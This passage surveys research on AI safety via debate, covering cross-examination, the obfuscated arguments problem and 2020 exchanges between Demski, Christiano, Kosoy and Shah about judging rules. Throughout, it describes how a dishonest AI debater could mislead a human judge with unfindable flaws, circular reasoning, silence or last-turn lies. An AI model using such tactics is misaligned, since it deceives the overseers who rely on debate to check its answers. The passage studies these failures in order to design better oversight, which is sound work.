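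For example, suppose a computation has 2¹⁰⁰ steps and runs on a machine whose memory is too large for the judge to read. Bob claims a false result. Alice wants to halve the computation repeatedly until a single wrong step remains, as in the earlier debates about primes. But Bob can give only a short, vague description of the machine's memory at the halfway point. Many exact memory states fit that description. Some follow from the start and others lead to Bob's result, but none does both. Whichever half Alice challenges, Bob can say he meant a state that makes that half correct.

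Cross-examination lets Alice ask a copy of Bob from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which half of the computation she will challenge. If its answers are consistent, they add up to a complete record of the computation, far longer than the transcript, which Bob never wrote out. Because his result is false, the record must contain a wrong step. Alice finds it and halves the computation until only that step remains, and the judge reads the few bits involved. If Bob changes one of those bits, Alice holds him to the record by quoting the copy's earlier answer. The proof assumes that Alice has enough computing power to find the wrong step.

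### Objections to cross-examination

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes for saved copies. In the first, the debate returns to the original statement after a surprising answer, the debater settles on a meaning, and the debate resumes from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep sending the debate back indefinitely.

The second substitute uses teams of two, with one member of each team leaving the room before the debate. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

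In reply to Barnes and colleagues, readers pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. A team with a 30% chance of winning could therefore raise it to 50% by challenging immediately, even if a wrong guess means losing. The challenge also leaks information. Afterwards, Alice's partner has read the whole debate and knows which meaning would help Alice, so a team might challenge just to coordinate its later answers. Allowing only one challenge would limit the leak, but a dishonest team could use it up early so that the honest team couldn't use it.

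One reader proposed asking Bob and his partner the same yes-or-no question and giving Alice the win if they disagreed. But Alice could ask something so obscure that even honest partners would disagree, and dishonest partners could agree to say yes to everything. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team method.

An AI system can be copied exactly, so no partner has to guess its answers. But Barnes and colleagues expect a different difficulty in training, because a debater does best when its answers surprise the opponent but match those of its own copies. They compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors, where all four players are identical and partners must choose the same move without a secret signal. They think cross-examination therefore has no equilibrium, so training with it might be unstable.

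### When neither debater can find the mistake

By August 2020, the team thought a practised honest debater should win. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes advertised for people skilled in argument and deception who believed they could prove the team wrong. Judges had five minutes to decide the final round. A screening test selected judges who reasoned carefully but missed at least one easy physics question. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano reported a dishonest strategy that they did not know how to remedy.

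The team had already found an early form of it in their 2019 work, which they called the long computation problem. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that water squirts farther from one pipe. She was fairly sure this was wrong, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake. The honest side could still offer the perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments, which recursion was meant to avoid.

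A counting example shows why halving fails here. Suppose the debaters know the total for a large range and can count small ranges exactly, but can only estimate the totals for ranges in between. Bob claims a total that is 8 too high, and to match it he adds one to the counts for eight of the 1,024 small ranges. Alice knows the total is wrong, but her estimates are too rough to show which half contains more of the excess, so she has to choose at random. Each choice discards half of the errors on average. After ten choices she reaches a single small range, which has an 8 in 1,024 chance of containing an error, or less than 1%.

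Barnes and Christiano call the general form the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument so large that neither debater can locate the flaw, though both may know one exists. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two large primes. Bob claims it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. Alice can prove that the number is not prime, so she knows that at least one of his claims is false. But if she could always tell which, she could find the factors, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. Bob can reply that her proof must also contain a mistake that he can't find.

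Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would succeed, because Alice could explain that checking her proof is much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about arguments that look ordinary. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They gave examples about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

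In formal logic, Bob can defend a false answer F by picking a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. He then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, his first claim is wrong. If A is true, his second claim is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one claim is wrong, and Alice can't tell which. Bob can split both claims again in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

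### Why the judge can't simply reject such arguments

Alice can honestly say that Bob's argument contains a false claim, but when the judge asks about any single claim, she has to say that it is 99.9% likely to be true. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), she can only guess at random which claim is false.

Suppose the judge initially thinks Bob's argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false claim. If the judge checks ten of the 1,024 claims at random and finds them all correct, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 49.8%. To bring it down to 10%, the judge would have to check about 910 claims.

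Now suppose Alice has a sound argument of the same length, and Bob says it contains a mistake he can't find. The judge hears the same thing in both cases. The table shows how often each argument would succeed under three possible rules.

| Rule for an argument of 1,024 claims | One false claim | No false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Check one claim at random and accept the argument if it is correct | 99.9% | 100% |
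| Check 512 claims at random and accept the argument if all are correct | 50% | 100% |
| Reject the argument if the opponent says it contains a mistake | 0% | 0% |

Under the first rule, a false argument succeeds almost as often as a sound one, so the verdict provides almost no training signal. The last rule stops Bob's argument but also penalizes Alice for giving a sound one, since Bob can always allege a mistake. Checking hundreds of claims distinguishes sound arguments from false ones but loses most of the benefit of debate. Barnes and Christiano note that, with enough resources to check that many claims, both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them.

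Honest arguments get long too, so the judge can't avoid the problem by insisting on short ones. An expert may reach an answer quickly using concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, but must then explain each shortcut in many simple steps. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 steps before it was half finished. If the judge is 99% sure of each of 30 steps and the errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is only 74%. Barnes and Christiano think even 99% confidence is probably too much to expect from a judge.

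Alice could instead try to show that Bob's whole approach is suspicious. But her reason may be an intuition from solving many similar problems, such as that arguments about energy tend to be simpler than arguments about forces, which she can't easily break down into steps for the judge.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explores a test of whether Bob can know what he claims. In the factoring example, Alice multiplies two primes of her own and asks a fresh copy of Bob where the factors of the product lie. If the copy gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance, she has shown that Bob claims knowledge he doesn't have. But the test requires Alice to make a problem with a known solution that Bob can't distinguish from the real one, which is too hard for some kinds of problem.

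Without a remedy, debate can settle far fewer questions than cross-examination seemed to allow. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has realistic computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA. These are, roughly, conclusions with a proof short enough to write out in full and check in polynomial time using random choices. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their arguments before the debate so that each could quote the other's contradictions. Barnes agreed this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out.

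The experimental evidence for the problem is weaker than the argument for it. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can win this way. The researchers had constructed such arguments and judged by eye that the flaws were hard to find, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them. The problem has still shaped later work. Buhl and colleagues treat it as the main way debate could fail to reach the result that a full examination of the argument would give. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose new rules to get around it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that these rules work only for problems that break down into parts in a sufficiently stable way.

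## Why three obvious rules fail (2020)

The OpenAI team found its rules by trial and error, whereas Abram Demski started from theory in *How should AI debate be judged?*, published on 15 July 2020. He assumed for the sake of argument that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding one, and asked what a human judge would have to do for debate to work. He tried three rules and rejected all of them. He described the post as thinking out loud, and was responding to the 2018 proposal because he hadn't yet read OpenAI's 2019 rules.

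### What a rule has to achieve

Demski requires a judging rule to have a truthful equilibrium, to give a useful training signal before debaters reach that equilibrium, and to be one that a real person would follow with some coaching.

A rule can meet some of these requirements and fail others. "Reward the debater whose answer is true" would give the right equilibrium and a good training signal, but a judge who could tell which answer is true wouldn't need a debate. Tossing a coin is easy for the judge but gives the debaters no training signal.

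Demski wants a rule that people can follow whether the debaters are bad or good, because experience changes how a judge reads a debate. A judge who has seen hundreds of clumsy debates has little reason to believe anything the debaters say, so a rule that requires trust is hard to follow, while a judge who has seen hundreds of good ones finds it hard to stay suspicious.

Buhl and colleagues set two similar requirements in 2025. Honesty must be the equilibrium, and it must remain so for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach it. For some problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

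### Adding up a list of numbers

Demski tests the rules on a problem from the comments on *AI safety via market making*. That post proposes an alternative to debate in which one model predicts what a person will end up believing and another tries to change the person's mind. In the problem, the debaters can add up a whole list of numbers, but the judge can add only two.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the total of the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6. Alice claims it is 32, and Bob correctly says it is 31. They use the halving method from the 2018 debate about primes, so Alice splits her total into 9 for the first half of the list and 23 for the second. The judge can confirm that 9 + 23 = 32 but can't check either half. Bob knows that the second half adds up to 22, so he challenges the 23, and Alice has to split that figure too.

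| Numbers in dispute | True sum | Alice's claim | How she supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 | 31 | 32 | 9 + 23 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 22 | 23 | 15 + 8 |
| 5, 9 | 14 | 15 | The judge adds 5 and 9 and gets 14 |

The judge has exposed the error by doing three additions. Each challenge halves the part of the list in dispute, so a list of n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, or 10 rounds for 1,024 numbers and 20 for about a million.

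The 2018 proof could assume a judge that followed the right procedure. Here the judge is a person who has been given an instruction and must decide whether to believe sums that nobody has checked.

The method also needs both debaters to break down their totals. If Alice says only "32", Bob has no breakdown to challenge. He can still prove his own total, but only by splitting every part of it until the judge has added up the whole list. That takes 7 additions for eight numbers and 1,023 for 1,024 numbers. The comment that introduced the problem used this difference to argue for debate over market making, though the market-making post's author disputed the argument.

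### Ruling for the likelier answer

Under honest judging, the judge hears the debate and then rules for the answer that seems more likely to be true. Demski would like this rule to work but thinks it gives a poor signal both early and late in training.

Early in training, this rule fails to reward much of what the debaters ought to learn. Suppose the judge is 60% confident in Alice's total of 32 before Bob catches her claiming that 5 + 9 = 15. At this stage, both debaters make such errors in 70% of debates when their total is right and in 80% when it is wrong, so the error is weak evidence. It lowers the judge's confidence in Alice's total only to 57%, so she still wins and Bob gets no reward for catching the error.

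Demski compares this with school debates. If judges there voted for the side they believed after hearing both, good arguments would rarely change the result, partly because the topics are so familiar that debaters can seldom say anything new.

A distrustful judge also gives the debaters no reason to learn halving. Suppose Alice has learned it perfectly. She splits 31 into 9 and 22, then 22 into 14 and 8, and the judge confirms that 5 + 9 = 14. The judge has only Alice's word for the sums of the other six numbers. Alice's honest explanation is hardly more convincing than the bare answer unless the judge believes Bob would have challenged a false figure.

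Later in training, the judge may trust the debaters too much. Demski imagines Alice answering first and taking the best answer, which leaves Bob to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will tend to believe Alice before Bob speaks. If first speakers are right 99% of the time, and Bob raises an objection that is ten times as likely when the first speaker is wrong, the judge's confidence in Alice drops only to about 91%. She still wins, so she can start giving false answers without always losing.

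Even catching Alice in a false statement may not help the judge. The statement could show that her total is wrong, or it could be a mistake with no bearing on the total. To work out which is more likely, the judge would need to know how often she makes false statements when her total is right and when it is wrong. At an honest equilibrium she never makes them, so the judge has no cases to learn from.

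In the discussion below his post, Demski concluded that a defence of honest judging would have to show that it works for moderately truthful debaters. He wasn't convinced that it does, particularly on questions that need long debates. He conceded that a moderately trusting judge might do better, but wanted to see an argument for that claim.

The judge could reward something other than the likelier answer. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats the choice of rule as a formal design problem and assumes that debaters care only about winning. In one of its examples, economists cite countries to persuade a politician, who announces that examples from countries with seven-letter names will be more impressive. The length of a name is irrelevant to the decision, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have one that qualifies. If one country in ten has a seven-letter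 name, an economist with 20 examples has an 88% chance of having at least one, compared with 41% for an economist with five.

### Accepting whatever goes unanswered

In school debates, judges often treat a claim as true if nobody answers it and false if somebody refutes it, unless the refutation is refuted, and so on. This rule would help with the list of numbers, because the judge could accept Alice's sum for each half unless Bob challenged it. But Demski calls it a terrible rule that rewards getting the last word, and doesn't examine it further.

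In the list example, Bob objects that the second half adds up to 22, not 23, and Alice replies that he has miscounted. Whatever the numbers actually add up to, 32 wins if the debate ends there, because her reply stands, and 31 wins if Bob has the last turn, because he can deny her reply.

The last word matters less if the debate is long enough to reach 5 + 9, a sum the judge can check. But a debater who knows when the debate will end can save a false claim for the final turn. Demski later suggested giving the debate the same chance of ending after every statement. If that chance were 10%, a false claim would go unanswered one time in ten, however late the debater made it.

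Irving and colleagues had suggested other ways to deal with an advantage from speaking order. The debaters could speak at the same time, they could hold a second debate with the order reversed, or the disadvantaged debater could get extra points, as the second player does in Go. These measures make the contest fairer, but they don't make an unanswered claim more reliable. If both debaters speak at once in the final round, the judge has two unanswered claims instead of one.

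Speaking second can also be an advantage when no formal rule covers unanswered claims. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found that debates in which the models took turns favoured the second debater. Carro and colleagues therefore avoided this format in their 2026 experiments and hid each debater's argument from the other until the round was over.

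### Punishing the first exposed falsehood

Demski took his third rule from the holiday example in the 2018 paper, where Alice loses if she abandons Alaska for Hawaii. Under this rule, the first debater to say something false loses, where "false" means that the judge thinks it is false, perhaps because of the opponent's evidence. If nobody says anything false, the judge falls back on honest judging. Demski first thought this would work because debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

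He then wrote a comic debate in which the rule fails. Alice, who speaks first, says that a list of numbers adds up to 92. When Bob asks for evidence, she says she has no incentive to provide any. Bob says the total is 91 and that the two halves add up to 50 and 41. Alice calls him a liar but won't say which figure is wrong. She explains that the judge trusts first speakers more, so she'll win as long as she says nothing Bob can refute.

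Bob protests that the game is broken if Alice won't split her total. She answers that the rules don't require it, and that the debate is too short to add up all the numbers, so the judge can only decide whom to trust. When Bob swears at her, she cites his language as proof of his bad character, and she wins. The dialogue doesn't include the correct total, but Alice would win whether or not hers was right.

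Alice's silence makes sense because every further statement is another chance to lose. Suppose Bob has a 2% chance of making a mistake Alice can expose each time he explains a step. Over seven steps, his risk of losing this way is about 13%. Alice avoids this risk by giving a total the judge can't check and then saying nothing more. The rule therefore discourages the explanations that would help the judge.

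It also removes the judge's reason to believe an unchallenged sum. In the halving method, the judge can check a sum of two numbers directly. The judge can trust an unchallenged sum of four because, if it were false, the opponent could have forced the debater to give a false sum of two. The same holds for eight numbers and so on. This reasoning works only if debaters must split a sum when challenged and the judge treats silence as agreement. The school-debate rule has the judge accept unchallenged claims but doesn't make debaters split them, and the rule against falsehoods does neither.

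A debater can also offer reasons that never lead to anything the judge can check. One comment in the market-making discussion gives the example of a debater who justifies 8 − 5 = 2 by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, then justifies 2 + 5 = 8 by claiming that 8 − 5 = 2. A judge would notice this circle with such small numbers, but might miss it with much longer equations. If the circle is longer than the debate, the opponent runs out of time before reaching the point where it repeats. Demski adds that a debater could give an endless chain of reasons, or stall.

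### How much depends on who answers first

Part of the case against honest judging depends on Demski's assumption that the debaters choose their own answers, that Alice chooses first and that the judge knows this. The 2018 paper doesn't require Bob to disagree with her, and Irving and colleagues stress that nobody has to lie.

Demski expected Bob to lie because two identical answers provide no training signal. He therefore assumed that the judge would decide ties in the first speaker's favour to encourage different answers. If Alice has already given the best answer, Bob's best chance of winning is then a plausible lie.

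The problem largely disappears if each debater has to defend a randomly assigned answer to a yes-or-no question, because speaking first is then no sign of being right. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his objections to honest judging, although it would still be unclear whether debaters usually expose false claims when they have enough time. Stein-Perlman reports a similar arrangement from Rohin Shah, who took part in the 2020 discussion. A model produces two possible outputs for a task, and each debater defends one, so neither gets first choice.

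Demski also considered not telling the judge which debater answered first. He thought this would mostly solve the problem, but a debater might argue that its opponent's answer looks like a reaction to its own.

His other objections still apply when the answers are assigned. Bob can expose a mistake without changing the judge's mind, and Alice can refuse to explain her total. How much the weak early signal matters depends on the debaters' starting ability. Buhl and colleagues plan to start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text, which may not need the judge to teach it how to split a sum.

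The post contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real judges or trained debaters would behave in these ways. Researchers still use honest judging, including in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues. But Demski's example shows that debaters need a reason to make claims specific enough for an opponent to attack, even when lies are easy to refute.

OpenAI's 2019 rules were an attempt to provide one. Demski read them during the discussion and said they cleared up some, but not all, of his confusion. Others replied with their own rules, and in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (December 2020), Demski proposed dropping zero-sum payoffs.

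## Rules offered in reply (2020)

Demski ended his post by asking whether any way of judging debates would fix the problems he found. Paul Christiano replied on 16 July 2020, the day after the post appeared, with an instruction that depends on how much of the debate remains. Two days later Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI alignment, defended honest judging and then proposed a different payoff.

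### Trusting a claim according to the rounds left

Christiano's instruction sets how far the judge should trust an unchallenged statement. If no rounds are left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge gives the best answer, assuming that each debater could have defended every statement in an N-round debate.

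An invented chess example shows how this trust builds up. The judge can recognise checkmate but can't plan ahead. Alice, playing White, claims that she can force mate in a certain number of moves. If Bob challenges her, they play it out, with one White move in each round. A false claim of mate in one fails after a single round, because Alice has no mating move to show. If a claim of mate in two is false, whatever Alice plays, Bob has a reply that leaves her unable to mate on the next move, and the judge will see her fail. The same reasoning applies to mate in three, four and so on.

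If Alice claims "mate in three" with four rounds left, Bob has one round to challenge her and three in which to survive, so his silence gives the judge good reason to believe her. With two rounds left, his silence is very weak evidence, because the debate would end before the mate even if she were right.

Demski suspected that this was the school-debate rule again, in which unanswered claims count as true, and asked what happens when somebody challenges a statement. Christiano pointed him to OpenAI's 2019 rules, under which the debaters spend the remaining rounds on the disputed claim and the judge rules only on that claim. By then the team was using revised rules that it had not yet published. In the revised version, the debaters return to the original question afterwards and can make new arguments or concede. A debater who has made a claim they can't defend eventually receives a penalty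 in addition to the result of the debate over that claim.

Christiano thought his instruction also gave debaters a reason to explain themselves. If Alice justifies her answer and Bob neither challenges the justification nor offers one of his own, Alice wins. A dishonest justification may work at first, but it will stop working once the opponent learns to challenge it.

### What silence proves

Early in training, Bob's silence may mean only that he missed the refutation. Suppose half of Alice's claims of forced mate are false, and Bob never challenges a true one. If he challenges 40% of the false ones, an unchallenged claim is true 62.5% of the time. Once he has learned to challenge 98% of them, that rises to 98%. A judge who follows the instruction exactly treats an unchallenged claim the same way in both cases.

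Christiano conceded that the assumption does not hold at the beginning of training. He said that even at the end, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to win an N-round debate by a significant margin.

Christiano did not think that more precise instructions were the bottleneck. The OpenAI team simply told its judges to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable. A debater whose arguments were simple enough to establish in the time available usually beat one whose arguments would make the opposite claim look just as reasonable, because the first was more helpful. Christiano saw the open research question as what a judge can conclude when two different answers both survive a debate of depth N. He hoped that the conclusions would get stronger as N grew.

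Sometimes a debate has too few rounds left to settle the question. Alice may say that White wins and Bob that the game is a draw, when any proof would take forty moves and only ten rounds remain. Irving and colleagues had described how a debater could justify ignorance in such cases. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve, then plays to hold out while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins in time, he has shown that the question could be answered; otherwise, Alice's ignorance was justified. It isn't enough for her to point out that very long games exist. Mathematicians have constructed games of Go lasting more than 10⁴⁷ moves, but professional games rarely go beyond 400.

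Christiano answered Demski's worry about circular arguments with a similar idea. If Alice says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". A circular argument never reaches anything self-evident, so the judge's doubt about the last claim passes back to the first. This stops a circular argument from looking like proof, but it leaves the judge unsure of the answer.

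### Paying the difference between two probabilities

Kosoy thought the judge should give an honest opinion. To address the weak early signal, Kosoy suggested that the system learn from more than its own wins and losses. It could start by training on debates between people. It could also observe people for a long time and learn to predict their behaviour, including how a judge will rule.

In the discussion that followed, she proposed a payoff for open questions. The judge states a probability p₁ that Alice's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that Bob's is. Alice receives p₁ − p₂, and Bob receives p₂ − p₁.

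| What happens | p₁ | p₂ | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge finds Alice's answer likelier | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bob exposes a small weakness in it | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Both give the same answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob exposes a serious flaw in the shared answer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities need not add up to 1. In the first row, the judge leaves a 10% chance that both answers are wrong.

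The second row partly addresses Demski's complaint that honest judging ignores arguments that fail to change the verdict. Bob still loses, but by less, so training can strengthen the habit of finding weaknesses. Irving and colleagues had already suggested giving Alice a score of a and Bob −a, but they did not say how a judge should calculate a. Kosoy's rule defines it as the difference between two beliefs. Bob still earns nothing for catching a lie if catching it doesn't change those beliefs.

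The formula also does not measure how useful an answer is. Asked when it will next rain, Alice might say "some time this year" and Bob "on Thursday". If the judge gives those answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.7, Alice wins by 0.29 with the less helpful answer. A judge using this payoff would need some instruction about what counts as a correct answer.

Kosoy expected both debaters to be honest in equilibrium. Alice and Bob each do best by giving the answer that the judge will end up thinking most probable, whatever the other answers. Demski objected that they would then say the same thing and learn nothing, which was why he had wanted ties to go to the first speaker. Kosoy replied that a payoff of 0 is only the middle of a scale from −1 to +1, so a learning algorithm should keep exploring rather than settle there. But she accepted that debaters with the same answer have no incentive to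 expose its flaws. As the last row shows, doing so hurts both equally.

### A coin flip hidden from the judge

Kosoy then pointed out a problem with her own rule. As the systems' answers improve, the judge may get used to stating high probabilities and stop examining the arguments. This can happen even if neither debater speaks first. The problem does not arise when the two sides argue for "yes" and "no", because the judge can't know in advance which side is right.

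Her remedy for open questions uses four agents. First, a coin flip makes one of two agents, A₁ and A₂, the proponent and the other the opponent. Only these two see the result. Each then gives an answer and drops out, and the other two agents, B₁ and B₂, debate those answers.

The proponent receives the judge's final probability for its answer, and the opponent receives the negative of that number. B₁ and B₂ still receive p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁. With final probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the payoffs are as follows.

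| Result of the coin flip | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ is the proponent | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| A₂ is the proponent | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The opponent's payoff depends only on how the judge rates the proponent's answer, so the opponent has a reason to disagree. Suppose A₁ is the proponent, A₂ is the opponent, and the judge would rate A₁'s answer at 0.9 if nobody attacked it. If A₂ repeats that answer, B₁ and B₂ will both receive 0 whatever they say, so neither has a reason to attack it, and A₂ receives −0.9. If A₂ gives a rival answer, B₂ gains by attacking A₁'s answer. If the attack lowers the rating to 0.7, A₂ receives −0.7.

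The judge knows that one answer came from an agent trying to do well and the other from an agent trying to undermine it, but doesn't know which is which, so must keep examining both. Kosoy assumed that B₁ and B₂ could inspect each other's internal computations but not those of A₁ and A₂, so they couldn't prove to the judge how the coin had landed.

The debaters could still argue about it, because an answer that an agent chose only for the sake of opposition may look that way. If a single model played all four parts, the debaters might also be good at guessing which answer it would give in each role. Kosoy said only that the judge "ostensibly" stays unbiased, and nobody in the thread replied to the scheme.

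### How to get two different answers

Much of the discussion concerned what Demski called symmetry. If Alice answers first and Bob must then give a different answer, the judge will expect Bob to be wrong. If they answer at the same time, they may well agree, since both are usually copies of one model, and then neither learns anything. A designer could make their answers differ without favouring either debater, but Demski thought both would then probably be lying, because both would have moved away from the best answer.

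Shah referred Demski to the symmetrical rules of Barnes and colleagues. Demski found that these rules settle who explains and who attacks, but he was concerned about a different asymmetry, which was who gets to choose an answer first. Kovařík suggested letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer, with a draw as the default result. He expected this to give a better equilibrium but a poor training signal.

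Several other remedies came up in the thread.

| Remedy | Could the judge tell who answered first? | Can both sides have the same answer? | Does it handle open questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign "yes" and "no" | Nobody chooses an answer | No | No |
| Draw new answers after a match | Nobody answers first | Not in the debates that count | Yes |
| Hide the order | Only if a debater gives it away | Rarely, since the second debater picks another answer | Yes |
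| Hide a coin flip (Kosoy) | The judge doesn't know which side is opposing | Yes, but the opponent has a reason to avoid it | Yes |
| Defend unrelated claims | Nobody answers first | Almost never | Only with specially worded claims |

**Assigned positions.** Demski liked the idea of assigning debaters their answers, but noted that when a debater can't choose an answer, it no longer makes sense to ask whether honesty is an equilibrium. He also passed on Misha Yagudin's criticism that yes-or-no questions are seldom as simple as they look. The useful answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and debaters who have to defend "yes" or "no" may argue about what the question means.

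**Resampling.** Shah proposed discarding any debate in which the two answers match, then drawing new answers or moving to a new question. A person or another model could decide whether two answers are the same. If a model gives one answer 98% of the time and each of two others 1% of the time, only about 4% of pairs will differ, so the designer needs around 25 pairs to get one debate. Shah thought training would probably be finished before this became a serious problem. If it wasn't, the designer could use importance sampling, which means deliberately choosing pairs that differ and weighting each debate to correct for how rarely the model would have produced that pair.

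Demski replied that a model may agree with itself long before it is right. Random variation in its answers might not help, because training could remove it. Most of the varied answers would be much worse than the usual one, and the right answer would rarely appear. When it did, a poorly trained model couldn't defend it.

Shah answered that this was an ordinary exploration problem. The designer could add an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over several answers, and reduce it as training went on. The model in the example has an entropy of 0.16 bits, while one that gave all three answers equally often would have 1.58 bits and so receive nearly ten times the bonus. Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

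In Shah's later arrangement, as Stein-Perlman describes it, each debater defends one of a model's two outputs, and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. The designer then trains the model on its original task, using the two outputs as an example of a better and a worse response. As in Kosoy's scheme, the agents that argue are not responsible for the answers.

**Hiding the order.** If the debaters can examine each other's internal computations, Alice might reveal the order by showing the judge that Bob had seen her answer before he chose his. Irving and colleagues had proposed sharing such information between debaters because it would make intentional lies trivial to discover, even if a debater could not always show the judge the refutation. Demski thought people might well want this kind of transparency, but it would defeat a method that depends on the judge not knowing the order.

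### Debates over unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which Demski relayed, drops the requirement that both sides answer the same question. The designer draws two claims, which may be unrelated. One player defends the first claim while a critic attacks it, and another pair does the same for the second. The defender of each claim is on a team with the critic of the other, and the judge decides which team did better.

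Suppose one claim is that a bridge needs repairs and the other is that a novel is a forgery. One team argues that the bridge needs repairs and the novel is genuine. The other argues that the bridge is sound and the novel is a forgery. The two claims will hardly ever be the same, so there is no need to keep the debaters from agreeing.

Demski thought the proposal also revealed a difficulty that is hidden in ordinary debate. Asked about a large irrigation project, one debater might talk about the flow of water and the other about who benefits from state-funded infrastructure. The judge has to compare these answers, even though it may be unclear whether they conflict or even differ. Shah agreed, but thought answers to the same question were meaningfully easier to compare. He also noted that the case for safety requires two equally matched players with an incentive to find flaws in each other's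 arguments, which Garrabrant's version also has, and doesn't depend on a shared question.

The proposal trains the system to defend claims instead of answering questions, which becomes a problem after training. To get answers, Garrabrant would ask it to defend a claim about its own advice, for instance that someone who wants to build a rocket ship will follow the first suggestion in the defence. To defend this claim well, the system has to make a good suggestion.

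After Barnes and colleagues published their 2019 rules, a reader raised a related idea of Garrabrant's with them. The reader said a yes-or-no debate could cover any question by asking, for example, whether to eat for dinner "whatever it is that you think I should eat". A member of the team was unsure that this would work, because under the OpenAI rules a debater settles what a question means by questioning a copy of whoever wrote it. The copy wouldn't know whether the question amounts to "should I eat potatoes tonight?", but it might be able to answer if the debater added "supposing that potatoes are what I think you should eat".

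Kosoy found the use of different questions interesting but did not think it would solve the problem of a judge who stops checking. If both teams usually make good arguments, the judge can become complacent about both.

### Whether debaters should know when the debate will end

Under Christiano's rules, the debaters know how long the debate will last. Demski pointed out that a debater can therefore get away with a false claim in any turn, not just the last, if refuting it would take more replies than remain. In the second-to-last turn, for example, a debater can make a false claim that takes two replies to refute.

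His remedy, random stopping, makes a lie equally risky in every turn. Suppose a false claim scores +1 if it goes unanswered and −1 if the opponent exposes it in the next statement. It always scores +1 in a known final turn. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each statement, the same claim scores −0.8 on average, whenever the debater makes it.

This helps most against lies that are quick to refute. The table shows how often a debate will last long enough to expose a false claim.

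| Statements needed to expose the claim | 10% chance of stopping each time | 2% chance of stopping each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |

If a debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each statement, a claim that takes ten statements to refute will go unrefuted about two times in three. A 2% chance makes this much less likely, but the judge then has to read an average of 49 more statements after any given one.

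Christiano's instruction deals with last-round lies differently. When no rounds remain, the judge accepts only what is self-evident, so an unsupported claim in the final turn should gain a debater little. But the judge has to know how many rounds remain, and random stopping prevents that. To use both rules, a designer would need to replace the number of rounds in Christiano's instruction with something else, such as the chance that the debate would have lasted long enough for a challenge to succeed.

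### The disagreement about large arguments

By the end of the discussion, Demski accepted that designers could probably solve the symmetry problem, though he thought the solution he favoured at the time was complicated. He still wasn't persuaded that honest judging would reward the right behaviour. Christiano thought this mattered less than it seemed, because if debate works, the judge will end up favouring the better answer, and a judge who knows that debate works will also believe that answer. He saw honest judging as a result of successful debate and did not rely on it to explain why debate should succeed.

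Demski and Christiano still disagreed most about factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a large problem by breaking it into parts small enough for someone to handle without seeing the whole. Demski thought that all his concerns could be met if researchers stopped tying debate to factored cognition and made a more modest claim for debate. Christiano said he mostly cared about the ambitious version, in which debate settles questions whose full justification is too large for any judge to read.

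Kosoy was also somewhat sceptical of factored cognition and had not realised that debate was supposed to depend on it. She thought debate would be useful even if a person could fully follow every answer, because an AI could find such answers far faster than all of humanity. She still worried that very powerful systems would manipulate people in strange ways. But she thought there might be a middle range of capability in which systems are better than people at finding answers and can lie only in conventional ways that an opponent could expose.

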